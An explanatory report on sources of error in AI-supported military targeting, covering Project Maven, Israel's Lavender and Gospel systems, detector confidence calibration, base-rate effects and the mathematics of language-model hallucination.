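# Sources of uncertainty in AI-enabled targeting: hallucination, prompt sensitivity and the limits of explainability

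## How AI systems take part in choosing targets

Targeting is how armed forces choose what to attack and with what. It includes searching for possible targets, judging whether an object is what it appears to be and whether the law allows an attack on it, choosing a weapon, and checking the result. For most of its history, people did this work with maps, photographs and, more recently, spreadsheets. Since the late 2010s, several armed forces have added AI decision-support systems, which use learned models to inform or recommend a military decision that a person then takes. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical settings that developers adjust using many examples. Older decision-support software, which dates from the 1970s, followed rules that experts wrote. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender,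 and the American Maven Smart System among the systems that militaries have adopted.

Learned models bring uncertainties that the older software did not have, or had less of. A language model can present a plausible but false statement as fact, which researchers call hallucination. Its answer can change when a user rewords a question without changing the meaning (prompt sensitivity). Often nobody, including its developers, can show why it gave a particular answer. How much these problems matter for a strike depends on the type of model and the step at which it is used.

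### Project Maven

The best-documented example is Project Maven, which US Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage, because the services were recording it faster than analysts could watch it. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. "Maven" refers to the whole programme, which includes models that recognise targets automatically. The Maven Smart System (MSS) is the software platform that came out of it. It displays a map where a user can see detections, pick a target, compare weapons and send an order.

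MSS grew from about 20,000 users in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. CSIS reports that American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran.

The most quoted figure about MSS is that 20 people now do the work of 2,000. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The brief reported that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, using roughly 20 people where the older cell had more than 2,000. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise. The corps achieved the result in its Scarlet Dragon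 exercises, which end with live fire at practice targets, so the figure compares performance in an exercise with performance in a war. The comparison covers headcount and output but not the share of nominations that were correct. CSIS repeats the figure, as do Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who date the achievement to 2022, but both rely on the same research and so do not confirm it independently.

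### From sensor data to damage assessment

Armed forces divide targeting decisions into slightly different stages. Probasco lists the stages for Scarlet Dragon as finding potential targets, identifying and locating them, narrowing them to the lawful ones, ranking those, assigning them to firing units, and firing. A planned air campaign goes through similar stages over about 72 hours. Suppose a satellite passes over a wood where an enemy missile battery may be hiding.

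The sensor data first has to reach a person. CSIS reports that the version of MSS at U.S. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals. At this step, software mainly sorts and combines the data. It can place the satellite image, a radio intercept from the same wood and last week's drone video on one map.

In the next step, identification, a model marks a shape among the trees and labels it "launcher". In MSS, a yellow box marks a potential target and a blue box marks friendly forces or a no-strike zone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels. Meanwhile, a language model may gather information about the site from earlier reports.

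If the analysts accept the label, somebody nominates the launcher as a target. Target nomination is the proposal of a person, object or place for attack, and it comes before approval. A model may rank the launcher against other candidates, assemble its file, draft the reasons for striking it and remove errors. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe air staffs that keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides, where a planner with an out-of-date copy can leave an object on the target list after colleagues have moved it to the no-strike list. A single shared database would prevent that mistake.

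Planners then choose a weapon, a task they call weaponeering. The choice depends on the object and on the effect they want, since putting a building out of use for a week takes different munitions from destroying it. Public accounts differ on whether AI can help with this task. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco judge that AI decision-support systems are unlikely to perform weaponeering reliably, though they are well suited to scheduling aircraft, which resembles parcel delivery. But according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that the courses of action Maven generated in Iran included the munitions to use. Both accounts can be true if planners rework what the software proposes, but how often they do so is not public.

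A commander approves or refuses the strike, usually with advice from a military lawyer. Models don't make this decision, but they may supply much of what the commander sees. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a target that is about to move. The analyst asks for options using only the aircraft already overhead, and the system returns one with a larger blast radius and a new estimate of civilian harm. The officers must weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the software has by then framed the decision, even though a human formally makes it.

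After the strike, analysts compare new images with old ones to assess the damage, and their findings feed the next target list. Detectors can help compare the images, and language models can help with the pilots' reports. If analysts wrongly conclude that the launcher survived, the same wood may end up on the next day's list.

### Detectors, scoring systems and language models

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one kind of military AI often do not apply to another, so people should name the system they mean. For targeting, it helps to distinguish three kinds of system.

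A detector takes an image or a signal and returns a label, a location and usually a score. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled, in Maven's case millions of images. It can miss an object, mark one that is not there or mislabel a real one. An analyst with a good enough picture can, at least in principle, spot any of these errors by looking at it.

Scoring systems rank people or places. They compare records, such as a person's movements and contacts, with those of known cases and return a number for how similar they are. Someone then decides how high the number must be to lead to action. The best-known example is Israel's Lavender, which rated people in Gaza as suspected militants. Face-matching software, such as the product Clearview AI offered to Ukraine, similarly ranks stored faces by their likeness to a photograph. A score is harder to check than a box drawn around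 a tank in an image, because whether a man belongs to an armed group depends on how membership is defined, and there may be no picture that settles it.

Language models take in and produce text. In MSS they appear to let users ask questions in plain language and search more broadly for patterns. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can absorb thousands of detections, identify patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action. When the models make mistakes, they produce false sentences that can read as well as true ones.

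In practice, different kinds of AI system are linked. CSIS describes a Palantir demonstration in which a language-model assistant received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. If a detection is mislabelled, the assistant bases its recommendations on the wrong label. If four successive steps were each right 95 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be right in only about 81 per cent of cases. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because each step uses the previous step's output, and human checks may catch some of them.

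### How a language model produces text

A language model computes, for any stretch of text, a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, and so on until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer x₁, x₂, …, xₙ to a prompt c is therefore a product:

P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

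Each choice conditions the later ones. Once a draft contains the word "launcher", the sentences that follow continue a text about a launcher.

How much chance enters each choice depends on a setting called temperature, T. The model gives each token i a raw score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the text so far is "The vehicle under the trees is a", and the scores are 2 for "truck", 1 for "launcher" and 0 for "tractor", with other words negligible. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so roughly one run in four produces "launcher". The probability of "truck" rises to 87 per cent at T = 0.5 and falls to 51 per cent at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the software always picks "truck". This makes the answer repeatable in most cases, though small differences in how computers carry out the arithmetic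 can still change it when the top scores are close. A repeatable answer can still be wrong, because the vehicle may be a launcher.

The prompt is all the text that the model receives before it answers, and the user's question is often a small part of it. The organisation that runs the system usually adds hidden instructions on the model's role and the format of its answers. It may also add retrieved documents, because the model's training data does not include recent material such as last night's drone reports. A separate program searches a database for passages that seem relevant to the question and pastes them into the prompt. If an artillery battery left on Tuesday and the search misses the report of its departure, the model has no information about the move. If the search returns an old report, the model may repeat it as current. Two analysts who type the same question an hour apart can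 get different answers because the database has changed.

### What is public about language models in targeting

According to CSIS, Anthropic's model Claude initially powered the language-model functions of MSS. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed "any lawful use" of Claude. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The Washington Post reported in March that the Pentagon had used Claude and MSS in planning attacks on Iran (Gungor, 2026, *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*).

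The clearest official statement came in June, when Stanley declared under oath that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was in use within Maven, according to an AFP report, Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. In the passage Gungor quotes, "MSS frontier workflows" enabled American forces to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Common Dreams attributed this to the Grok model itself, but the quoted words refer more broadly to workflows on a platform where detectors and people also do part of the work. Justice Department lawyers also had a reason to stress how much the military needs Grok, because they filed the statement to defend an xAI data centre's gas turbines against an environmental lawsuit.

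An unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. One anonymous official is weak evidence for either figure, and neither figure measures accuracy.

Outsiders lack much of the information they would need to judge the risk. Public accounts do not establish which nominations in Iran a language model drafted or ranked, what instructions and documents its prompts contained, or how often reviewers rejected its output. The Arms Control Association reports that critics have blamed overreliance on AI for damage to civilian sites in Iran, while the White House has claimed that every target was a legitimate military one. Outsiders cannot test either claim about the software's role without these details. Some of the omissions are deliberate, since Probasco considered it inappropriate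 to publish details of an operational system. According to Vincent (2026), *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, experts urged the Pentagon in November 2026 to share more with the public, as its AI office had done before it was renamed on Trump's orders.

### Error and uncertainty

An error is a mismatch between an output and the facts. Labelling a tractor a "tank" is an error, and so was the claim in a 2026 intelligence report, reportedly written in part with AI, that a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. Uncertainty means being unable to tell, from the information one has, which of several answers is right. An analyst may be very unsure of a correct label, and a system may be wrong with no sign of doubt in its output. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that image classifiers can attach high confidence to wrong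 answers, and that militaries generally lack tools to detect such failures automatically.

Uncertainty has several sources, which need different remedies. Some uncertainty comes from noise in the world, and statisticians call this kind aleatoric. For example, a real launcher and a decoy may return the same radar signal when they are under a camouflage net. More training on that signal will not help a system tell them apart, but another kind of sensor might.

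Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, comes from missing knowledge. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the classic example of a classifier that learned from winter or European scenes and then has to find tanks in a desert. The desert images may be sharp, but the model lacks examples of such scenes. This difference between training or test data and the data in use is called distribution shift. New examples can help. Probasco reports that during the development of MSS, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and the developers worked with them to improve it across conditions.

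Another source of uncertainty is that the model's output can vary. A language model might describe a building as a "command post" on one run and a "possible storage site" on the next, even though neither the building nor the reports about it have changed. The cause may be random token sampling or a small change in the wording of the prompt.

One case can involve more than one source of uncertainty. A low-resolution image lacks detail that no observer can recover, and it also differs from the sharp images on which developers may have trained the classifier. Retraining on coarse images addresses the mismatch but does not restore the missing detail. Repeating a query shows only whether the answer is stable. If a model labels a building a command post all fifty times, the analyst still does not know whether the prompt included the latest report on it.

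## Why a detector's confidence score is not the chance that it is right

When detection software shows "tank, 0.95" next to a box on the screen, it has computed the 0.95 without any information on how often such labels turn out to be correct. An analyst may therefore be wrong to read the score as a 95 per cent chance that the object is a tank. The score sometimes matches how often such labels are correct, depending on how developers trained the model and how closely the new images resemble the training images.

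### From raw scores to numbers that sum to one

A classifier assigns an input one label from a fixed list, and a detector does this for each box it draws. The network computes a raw score for each label, and this score can be any number. Softmax, the formula that gives a language model its token probabilities, then converts the scores into shares, here with T = 1.

A detector might give a box raw scores of 4 for "tank", 0.5 for "truck" and 0 for "tractor". The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 1.6 and 1, which are 95, 3 and 2 per cent of their total. The largest share is the detector's confidence. Some detectors convert each label's score separately, so the results need not sum to one, but they have the same problem.

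Any three raw scores would give shares that are positive and add up to one, as probabilities do, so these properties do not make a share the chance that the label is right. If every raw score were twice as large, the confidence would rise to 99.9 per cent, but the label would still be "tank" and the network would be right and wrong about the same images.

The size of the raw scores comes from training, which penalises the network for giving the correct label a low probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes how this can lead to overconfidence. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still reduce the penalty by making it more confident about them. The network then also becomes more confident about new images, which it mislabels more often. In one run on small photographs in 100 categories,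 the share of wrong labels on test images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the probabilities got worse. Developers who train for accuracy alone may therefore end up with a more overconfident model.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers given at that confidence are right. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

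P(label is correct | confidence = p) = p

Of all the boxes with a score of 0.8, for example, 80 per cent should have the right label. No finite test can check this for every value of p, so researchers group outputs with similar confidence into bins. For each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of correct labels. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

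ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of outputs in bin m and n is the total. The following made-up test has 1,000 boxes.

| Confidence | Boxes | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.060 |

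The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.10, or ten percentage points. In the top bin, which holds the boxes an analyst has least reason to check twice, the scores imply 25 mistakes, but there were 85 in the test.

A detector can have a low ECE even if its scores are uninformative or wrong for some kinds of object. A classifier that gave every box a confidence of 0.7 and labelled 70 per cent of them correctly would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would not help anyone tell correct labels from incorrect ones. Errors can also cancel out within a bin if the model is overconfident about tanks and underconfident about trucks. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) reports that one detector's calibration error grew towards the edges of the image and varied with the size of the box. ECE also covers only the boxes that the detector draws, so it leaves out any launcher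 that the detector misses.

### Overconfidence in older and newer networks

Guo and colleagues compared neural networks of their time with a much smaller design from 1998. On photographs in 100 categories, the 1998 network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 5 per cent. A newer one with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.5 per cent, although it was more accurate. Across their image and text tasks, ECE was typically between 4 and 10 per cent. Larger networks tended to be worse calibrated, but the researchers did not claim to have shown the cause.

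They also found a simple remedy, temperature scaling. Developers leave the network as it is and choose a new T for the softmax formula, using labelled examples held back from training. With T = 2, the tank in the earlier example would get a confidence of 76 per cent instead of 95. The label stays the same, because dividing every score by the same number does not change which is largest. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent.

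The 2017 result suggested that networks would become more overconfident as they became more accurate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 models and found no such general trend. Several newer designs were accurate and well calibrated, and their calibration worsened less on altered images.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then found large errors in the opposite direction. ConvNeXt, a recent network, labelled 86.2 per cent of standard test photographs correctly but had an ECE of 0.094, because it was less confident than its accuracy justified. An older design with 81.8 per cent accuracy had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

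Neural networks are not necessarily overconfident, so knowing that a targeting system uses one does not reveal whether its scores are too high or too low. Results on web photographs may also not apply to other images. When Hekler and colleagues retrained networks on four kinds of medical image, the ranking of the designs changed. Satellite and radar images also differ from web photographs, so an armed force would have to measure its own detector's calibration on its own images.

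### What happens when conditions change

Even a good measurement holds only for data like the test data. Suppose developers train a tank detector on summer images. Training adjusts the network so that certain patterns, such as a tracked outline or the shadow of a gun barrel, raise the score for "tank". The developers then use held-back images from the same summer to fit the temperature and choose a threshold. They choose 0.6, so the screen shows a box only when the confidence is at least 0.6. In their tests, the detector finds 90 per cent of the tanks at this threshold.

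Snow then hides the tanks' outlines and removes their shadows, so the scores for many tanks fall below 0.6 and their boxes disappear. The software keeps using the temperature setting and threshold from summer because nothing in it checks whether they still fit. An analyst sees fewer boxes, just as they would if the tanks had left.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a detector for self-driving cars, trained on one collection of street scenes and tested on another, erred mostly by missing objects. In a separate self-driving study with fog, recalibration improved the confidence scores, but the detector still became worse at locating objects. Researchers in both studies set the thresholds using data like the training data, so the thresholds could not guarantee a particular miss rate in the new conditions.

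New equipment causes a different failure. A classifier can choose only from its list of labels, and a detector's list usually includes "background", meaning nothing of interest. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) reports that existing detectors classified unfamiliar kinds of objects as background with high probability. A detector might therefore draw no box around a launcher of a new design, so the analyst would have no low score as a warning. If the launcher looks enough like a fuel truck, the detector might instead mislabel it as one with high confidence.

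Unfamiliar terrain changes an object's surroundings. Maven's training images reportedly came disproportionately from deserts, and its success rate fell elsewhere. A network trained on such images may have learned to treat sand as part of the evidence for a vehicle, since nothing in training forces it to separate an object from its usual background.

Decoys differ from weather and terrain because an enemy designs them to get a high score. Suppose a detector gives 100 objects a score of 0.95 and 95 of them are tanks, so it is perfectly calibrated at that score. The enemy then puts out 95 inflatable tanks that look identical to real ones from above, and these also score 0.95. Now only 95 of the 195 objects with that score, or 49 per cent, are tanks. The detector has not changed, and temperature scaling would not distinguish the real tanks from the decoys.

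In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in 2020, the algorithm identified a target that Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes as an inflatable tank. The Bloomberg account in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) calls it a decommissioned tank. If it was inflatable, a detection that would be an error in a war was counted as a success in the exercise.

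Recalibrating for the new conditions normally requires labelled examples from those conditions. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes recalibration without such labels as difficult, and notes that the errors can differ by type of object, size and region. Early in a war, an armed force may have few confirmed images of the enemy's equipment in the local landscape.

Using the old correction can make calibration worse. Hekler and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on clean photographs and applied it to heavily corrupted ones. At the highest level of corruption, this raised the ECE of one network, EVA, by 0.034. The likely reason is that EVA was underconfident on clean images, so the correction raised its confidence. Corruption then lowered its accuracy more than its confidence, which left the corrected scores too high. However, the 2022 review of detectors found that calibration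 could improve under changed conditions when the new images were easier.

### Why confidence can rise on strange inputs

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, almost always become more confident as an input moves further from their training data, once it is far enough away. A ReLU network is built from units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. As the input moves away from the training data in a fixed direction, each of the network's raw scores therefore follows a straight line that bends where a unit switches on or off. The number of bends is finite, so after the last one each raw score changes at a constant rate.

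The scores of two labels will usually change at different rates, so the gap between them keeps growing. Softmax calculates confidence from such gaps alone. With two labels, a gap of 1 gives a confidence of 73 per cent, a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent and a gap of 10 gives 99.995 per cent. Confidence rises even though the training data contained nothing like the input, because softmax doesn't measure how similar the input is to that data.

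This argument has a limit for images. A pixel cannot be darker than black or brighter than white, so an image cannot be infinitely far from the training images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence therefore cannot become arbitrarily high, though infinitely many inputs can still get high confidence.

One remedy, from Hein's team, is to train networks to give low confidence on artificial inputs far from the training images. The team reported that this worked without raising the error rate on ordinary images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class and proves that, for ReLU networks, this class gets the highest score when the input is far enough from the training data. Both methods help with inputs that are very different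 from the training data, but a decoy is a harder case because its image is close to that of a real tank.

### Rare targets and false alarms

The share of correct alerts also depends on how rare the targets are. Suppose a detector examines 100,000 objects, of which 1,000 are real targets. It finds 90 per cent of the targets and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the other objects.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
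|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Other objects | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 2,880 alerts are correct, or about 31 per cent. Yet the detector classified 97,920 of the 100,000 objects correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 97.9 per cent. The false alerts outnumber the true ones because there are 99 other objects for every target. The same detector's alerts would be right 83 per cent of the time if 10,000 of the objects were targets, and about 4 per cent of the time if only 100 were.

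Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more targets. If a higher threshold lowered the detection rate to 70 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 0.2 per cent, the detector would give 700 true alerts and 198 false ones. About 78 per cent of alerts would then be right, but it would miss 300 targets instead of 100.

The chance that a detector is right at a given confidence score also depends on how rare the target is. If developers calibrate a detector on a test set in which half the objects are tanks, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that the object is a tank. In a region where tanks and other objects look just as they did in the test set, but only one object in 100 is a tank, the same score means odds of 19 to 99, or a chance of about 16 per cent.

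American police have had a similar problem with number-plate cameras. In Roseville, California, police reviewed 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 about stolen vehicles or vehicles linked to serious crimes. The cameras had misread the plate in 71 per cent of them, according to Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026). Flock, which makes the cameras, says they read more than 96 per cent of characters correctly in optimal conditions.

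Both figures can be true. If a plate has seven characters and the errors are independent, a camera that reads 96 per cent of characters correctly will read about 75 per cent of whole plates correctly. Very few passing cars are stolen, so false matches can outnumber real ones even if only a small share of misread plates happen to match a wanted plate. Flock also blames local conditions, including older hardware and cameras further from the road than it recommends.

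Flock's license plate cameras in Roseville, California, read a 9 on one man's plate as an 8 at least six times. Because the alerts repeated the same error, six were no better evidence than one. The same would apply to a detector that labels a tractor "tank" on six successive drone passes. Sims reports in *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* that Roseville requires officers to verify each alert, and that none of the false ones led to a traffic stop.

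### Published accuracy figures for Maven

The few public accuracy figures for Maven are old. About a week after its first combat trials began in late 2017, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to a Defense One report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

The most quoted comparison of Maven with people comes from Bloomberg, which reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. In snow, Maven's figure could fall to 30 per cent. The objects, the images and probably the scoring differed between the 2017 figure of 80 per cent and the 2024 figure of 60 per cent, so the drop does not show that Maven got worse.

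The 2024 figures also do not establish what share of Maven's alerts were correct, which is what a user would most need to know. "Correctly identified a tank 60 per cent of the time" probably means that Maven found 60 of every 100 tanks, but it could mean that 60 of every 100 "tank" labels were right. On the first reading, the figure does not include a rate of false alarms, so nobody can calculate the share of correct alerts from it.

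No newer figures of this kind appear to be public. Recent accounts of Maven instead give the numbers of users and targets struck. The models have also changed since 2024, so the old percentages should not be applied to the war in Iran.

Strike results provide a different kind of evidence. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version published by Airwars, which records civilian casualties, covers Maven's early use in Somalia, where American strikes and civilian deaths rose after its introduction. But changes in US policy also contributed to the rise, according to a summary of the investigation, Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, so the rise alone cannot show how the software affected accuracy.

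The same summary describes a 2019 strike near Barisha, Syria, during the raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle carrying a farm labourer and two friends, and a ground commander called in an attack. The friends died and the labourer lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but a count of correctly labelled vehicles would not show whether the people inside were fighters.

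### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel has used software to answer that second kind of question. Its two best-known systems are the Gospel, which proposes mainly buildings and other structures, and Lavender, which focuses on people. Israel's signals-intelligence unit, Unit 8200, developed the Gospel. The system searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that appear to belong to the enemy and recommends targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on.

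Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, claimed that in the war of May 2021 the targeting division produced 100 targets a day with the Gospel's help, up from 50 a year, and that Israel attacked half of them. At that rate, Israel would have attacked about 550 of these targets in eleven days of fighting. Another account attributes only about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck in that war to the Gospel. Kohavi may have been counting every target the division produced.

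An after-action report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America found that the Gospel's data had examples of targets but lacked examples of non-targets, because analysts had discarded intelligence that they judged not to show a target. Without examples of non-targets, a model has little to learn the difference from, and testers have few cases in which to count false alarms. The institute's vice president said he hoped the military had since fixed this.

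Public knowledge of Lavender comes largely from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2024. The outlets shared the officers' accounts with The Guardian. The officers said Lavender had at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They also said the military checked a sample of the names, found 90 per cent correct, and then approved the list for wide use in recommending targets.

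They also described a program called "Where's Daddy?", which tracked suspected militants until they were at home, where the military then bombed them. Misidentifying one person could therefore get a whole family killed. One officer defended using Lavender for junior militants by saying that there was no time in wartime to investigate each one fully, so the military accepted the software's margin of error.

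The Israeli military disputes this account and denies using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is a terrorist. It describes the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and says that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently. If analysts did so effectively, the 10 per cent error rate would apply to the list before review, and the error rate of strikes would be lower. The officers' accounts suggest that the check was often minimal.

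If the officers are right about the sample, the 90 per cent is a more useful kind of number than Maven's 60, because it gives the share of listed names that were correct and so already accounts for how rare militants are in the population. If the sample was representative of a list of 37,000, about 3,700 of the men on it were wrongly listed. The figure would no longer apply if the military later lowered the score needed to get on the list, because the added names would be weaker matches.

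A detection can be judged correct only if the category is clearly defined. A closer photograph can usually show whether an object is a tank, but no photograph can show whether a man is a militant. He may fight, cook for fighters, work as a policeman under a Hamas government, or have left the group years ago. Bianca Baggiarini of the Australian National University has argued that AI works better where concepts are objective and stable, and that even people often fail to tell combatants from civilians.

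Suppose checkers take 100 names from the list and find some link to Hamas for 90 of them. The list is 90 per cent accurate if any link counts. But if 25 of those 90 are policemen, clerks or former members, a checker who counts only current fighters would get 65 per cent from the same names and intelligence.

The 90 per cent figure also depends on what evidence the checkers used. If they consulted the same phone records and contact lists that produced the score, the software may wrongly flag a man who shares a phone with a militant cousin, and the checker may then make the same mistake. The figure would then measure how often the checkers reached the same result as Lavender, and the share of civilians on the list could be higher than one in ten.

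## Why language models state falsehoods with confidence

While a detector can mislabel a real object, a language model can describe a delivery, a meeting or a whole military unit that never existed. Such an output is called a hallucination, a plausible falsehood stated as fact. The term is a loose metaphor, since the model does not perceive anything.

The apparent confidence comes from the sentence's wording. "The vehicle under the trees is a launcher" reads the same whether the model gave "launcher" a probability of 24 per cent, as in the earlier example, or 99 per cent.

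### Hallucinations and other false outputs

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes intrinsic errors, which contradict the material supplied to the model, from extrinsic errors, which contradict the outside world. Suppose an analyst asks a model for a summary of a drone report that two trucks entered a compound at 06:40. If the summary has the trucks leaving, the error is intrinsic, and the analyst can find it by rereading the report. If the analyst instead asks who owns the compound, without supplying any document, and the model names a company that does not exist, the error is extrinsic, and the analyst needs another source to discover it.

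Some sentences, such as "Two trucks delivered ammunition," neither contradict the drone report nor have any support in it. The ammunition claim may be true, but it is still a problem in a target file because a reader will assume that the drone recorded the ammunition.

Hallucination differs from lying because a model can hallucinate without believing its statement is false or intending anyone to believe it.

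Stale data also lead to false statements. A model can accurately repeat a report of an artillery battery's position and still be wrong because the battery has since moved. In a faulty inference, the model has correct information but draws a conclusion that does not follow from it, for example that a compound must hold weapons because it has guards and trucks.

The resulting sentences can look identical, but the remedies differ. Stale data require newer reports, and a faulty inference requires someone to check the reasoning. If the model hallucinated a delivery, an analyst who looks for the source will not find one. The boundaries between these kinds of error are not sharp, but the mathematics below does not depend on them because every plausible but wrong output counts as an error.

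### Why generating true statements is harder than recognising them

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they produce a base model by fitting it to a very large collection of text, so that it gives high probability to similar text. In post-training, they adjust the base model to answer questions, follow instructions and avoid falsehoods.

Kalai's team, three of whom worked at OpenAI, proved that a base model would produce errors even if its pretraining text contained none. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, is a peer-reviewed version of the argument.

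The proof uses an imaginary test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the statements in the test are true ones from the same source as the training text. The other half are errors, drawn evenly from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test. If there are |E| plausible errors, the rule is to classify a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. The theorem then relates the model's mistakes on the test to the errors it generates:

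err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_IIV is the share of test statements it misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration at a single threshold. It is the difference between how often the model assigns a probability above 1/|E| to its own outputs and how often it does so to real text.

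The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of misclassification. In one kind, the model gives an error a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. The test presents that error with probability 1/(2|E|), so the model generates it more than twice as often as the test presents it.

The model may also give true statements a probability below the threshold. Suppose 30 per cent of real text falls there. True statements make up half the test, so this adds 15 percentage points to the misclassification rate. A calibrated model also produces about 30 per cent of its output from below the threshold. Each valid statement there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, which is a small share. The rest of the 30 per cent is errors, so the error rate is again about twice the misclassification rate.

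The bound can be close to the actual error rate, as the example of a birthday shows. Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error. It therefore gets only the false half of the test right, which makes err_IIV one half. The valid answers are the correct date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364. No model output or real text has a probability above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 99.5 per cent, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7 per cent.

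Calibration matters to the result because a model can avoid errors by being poorly calibrated. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but its calibration error, δ, would be large, since real text seldom consists of that phrase. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, if δ were not zero, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor would make the model fit its training text better, and training tends to make such improvements.

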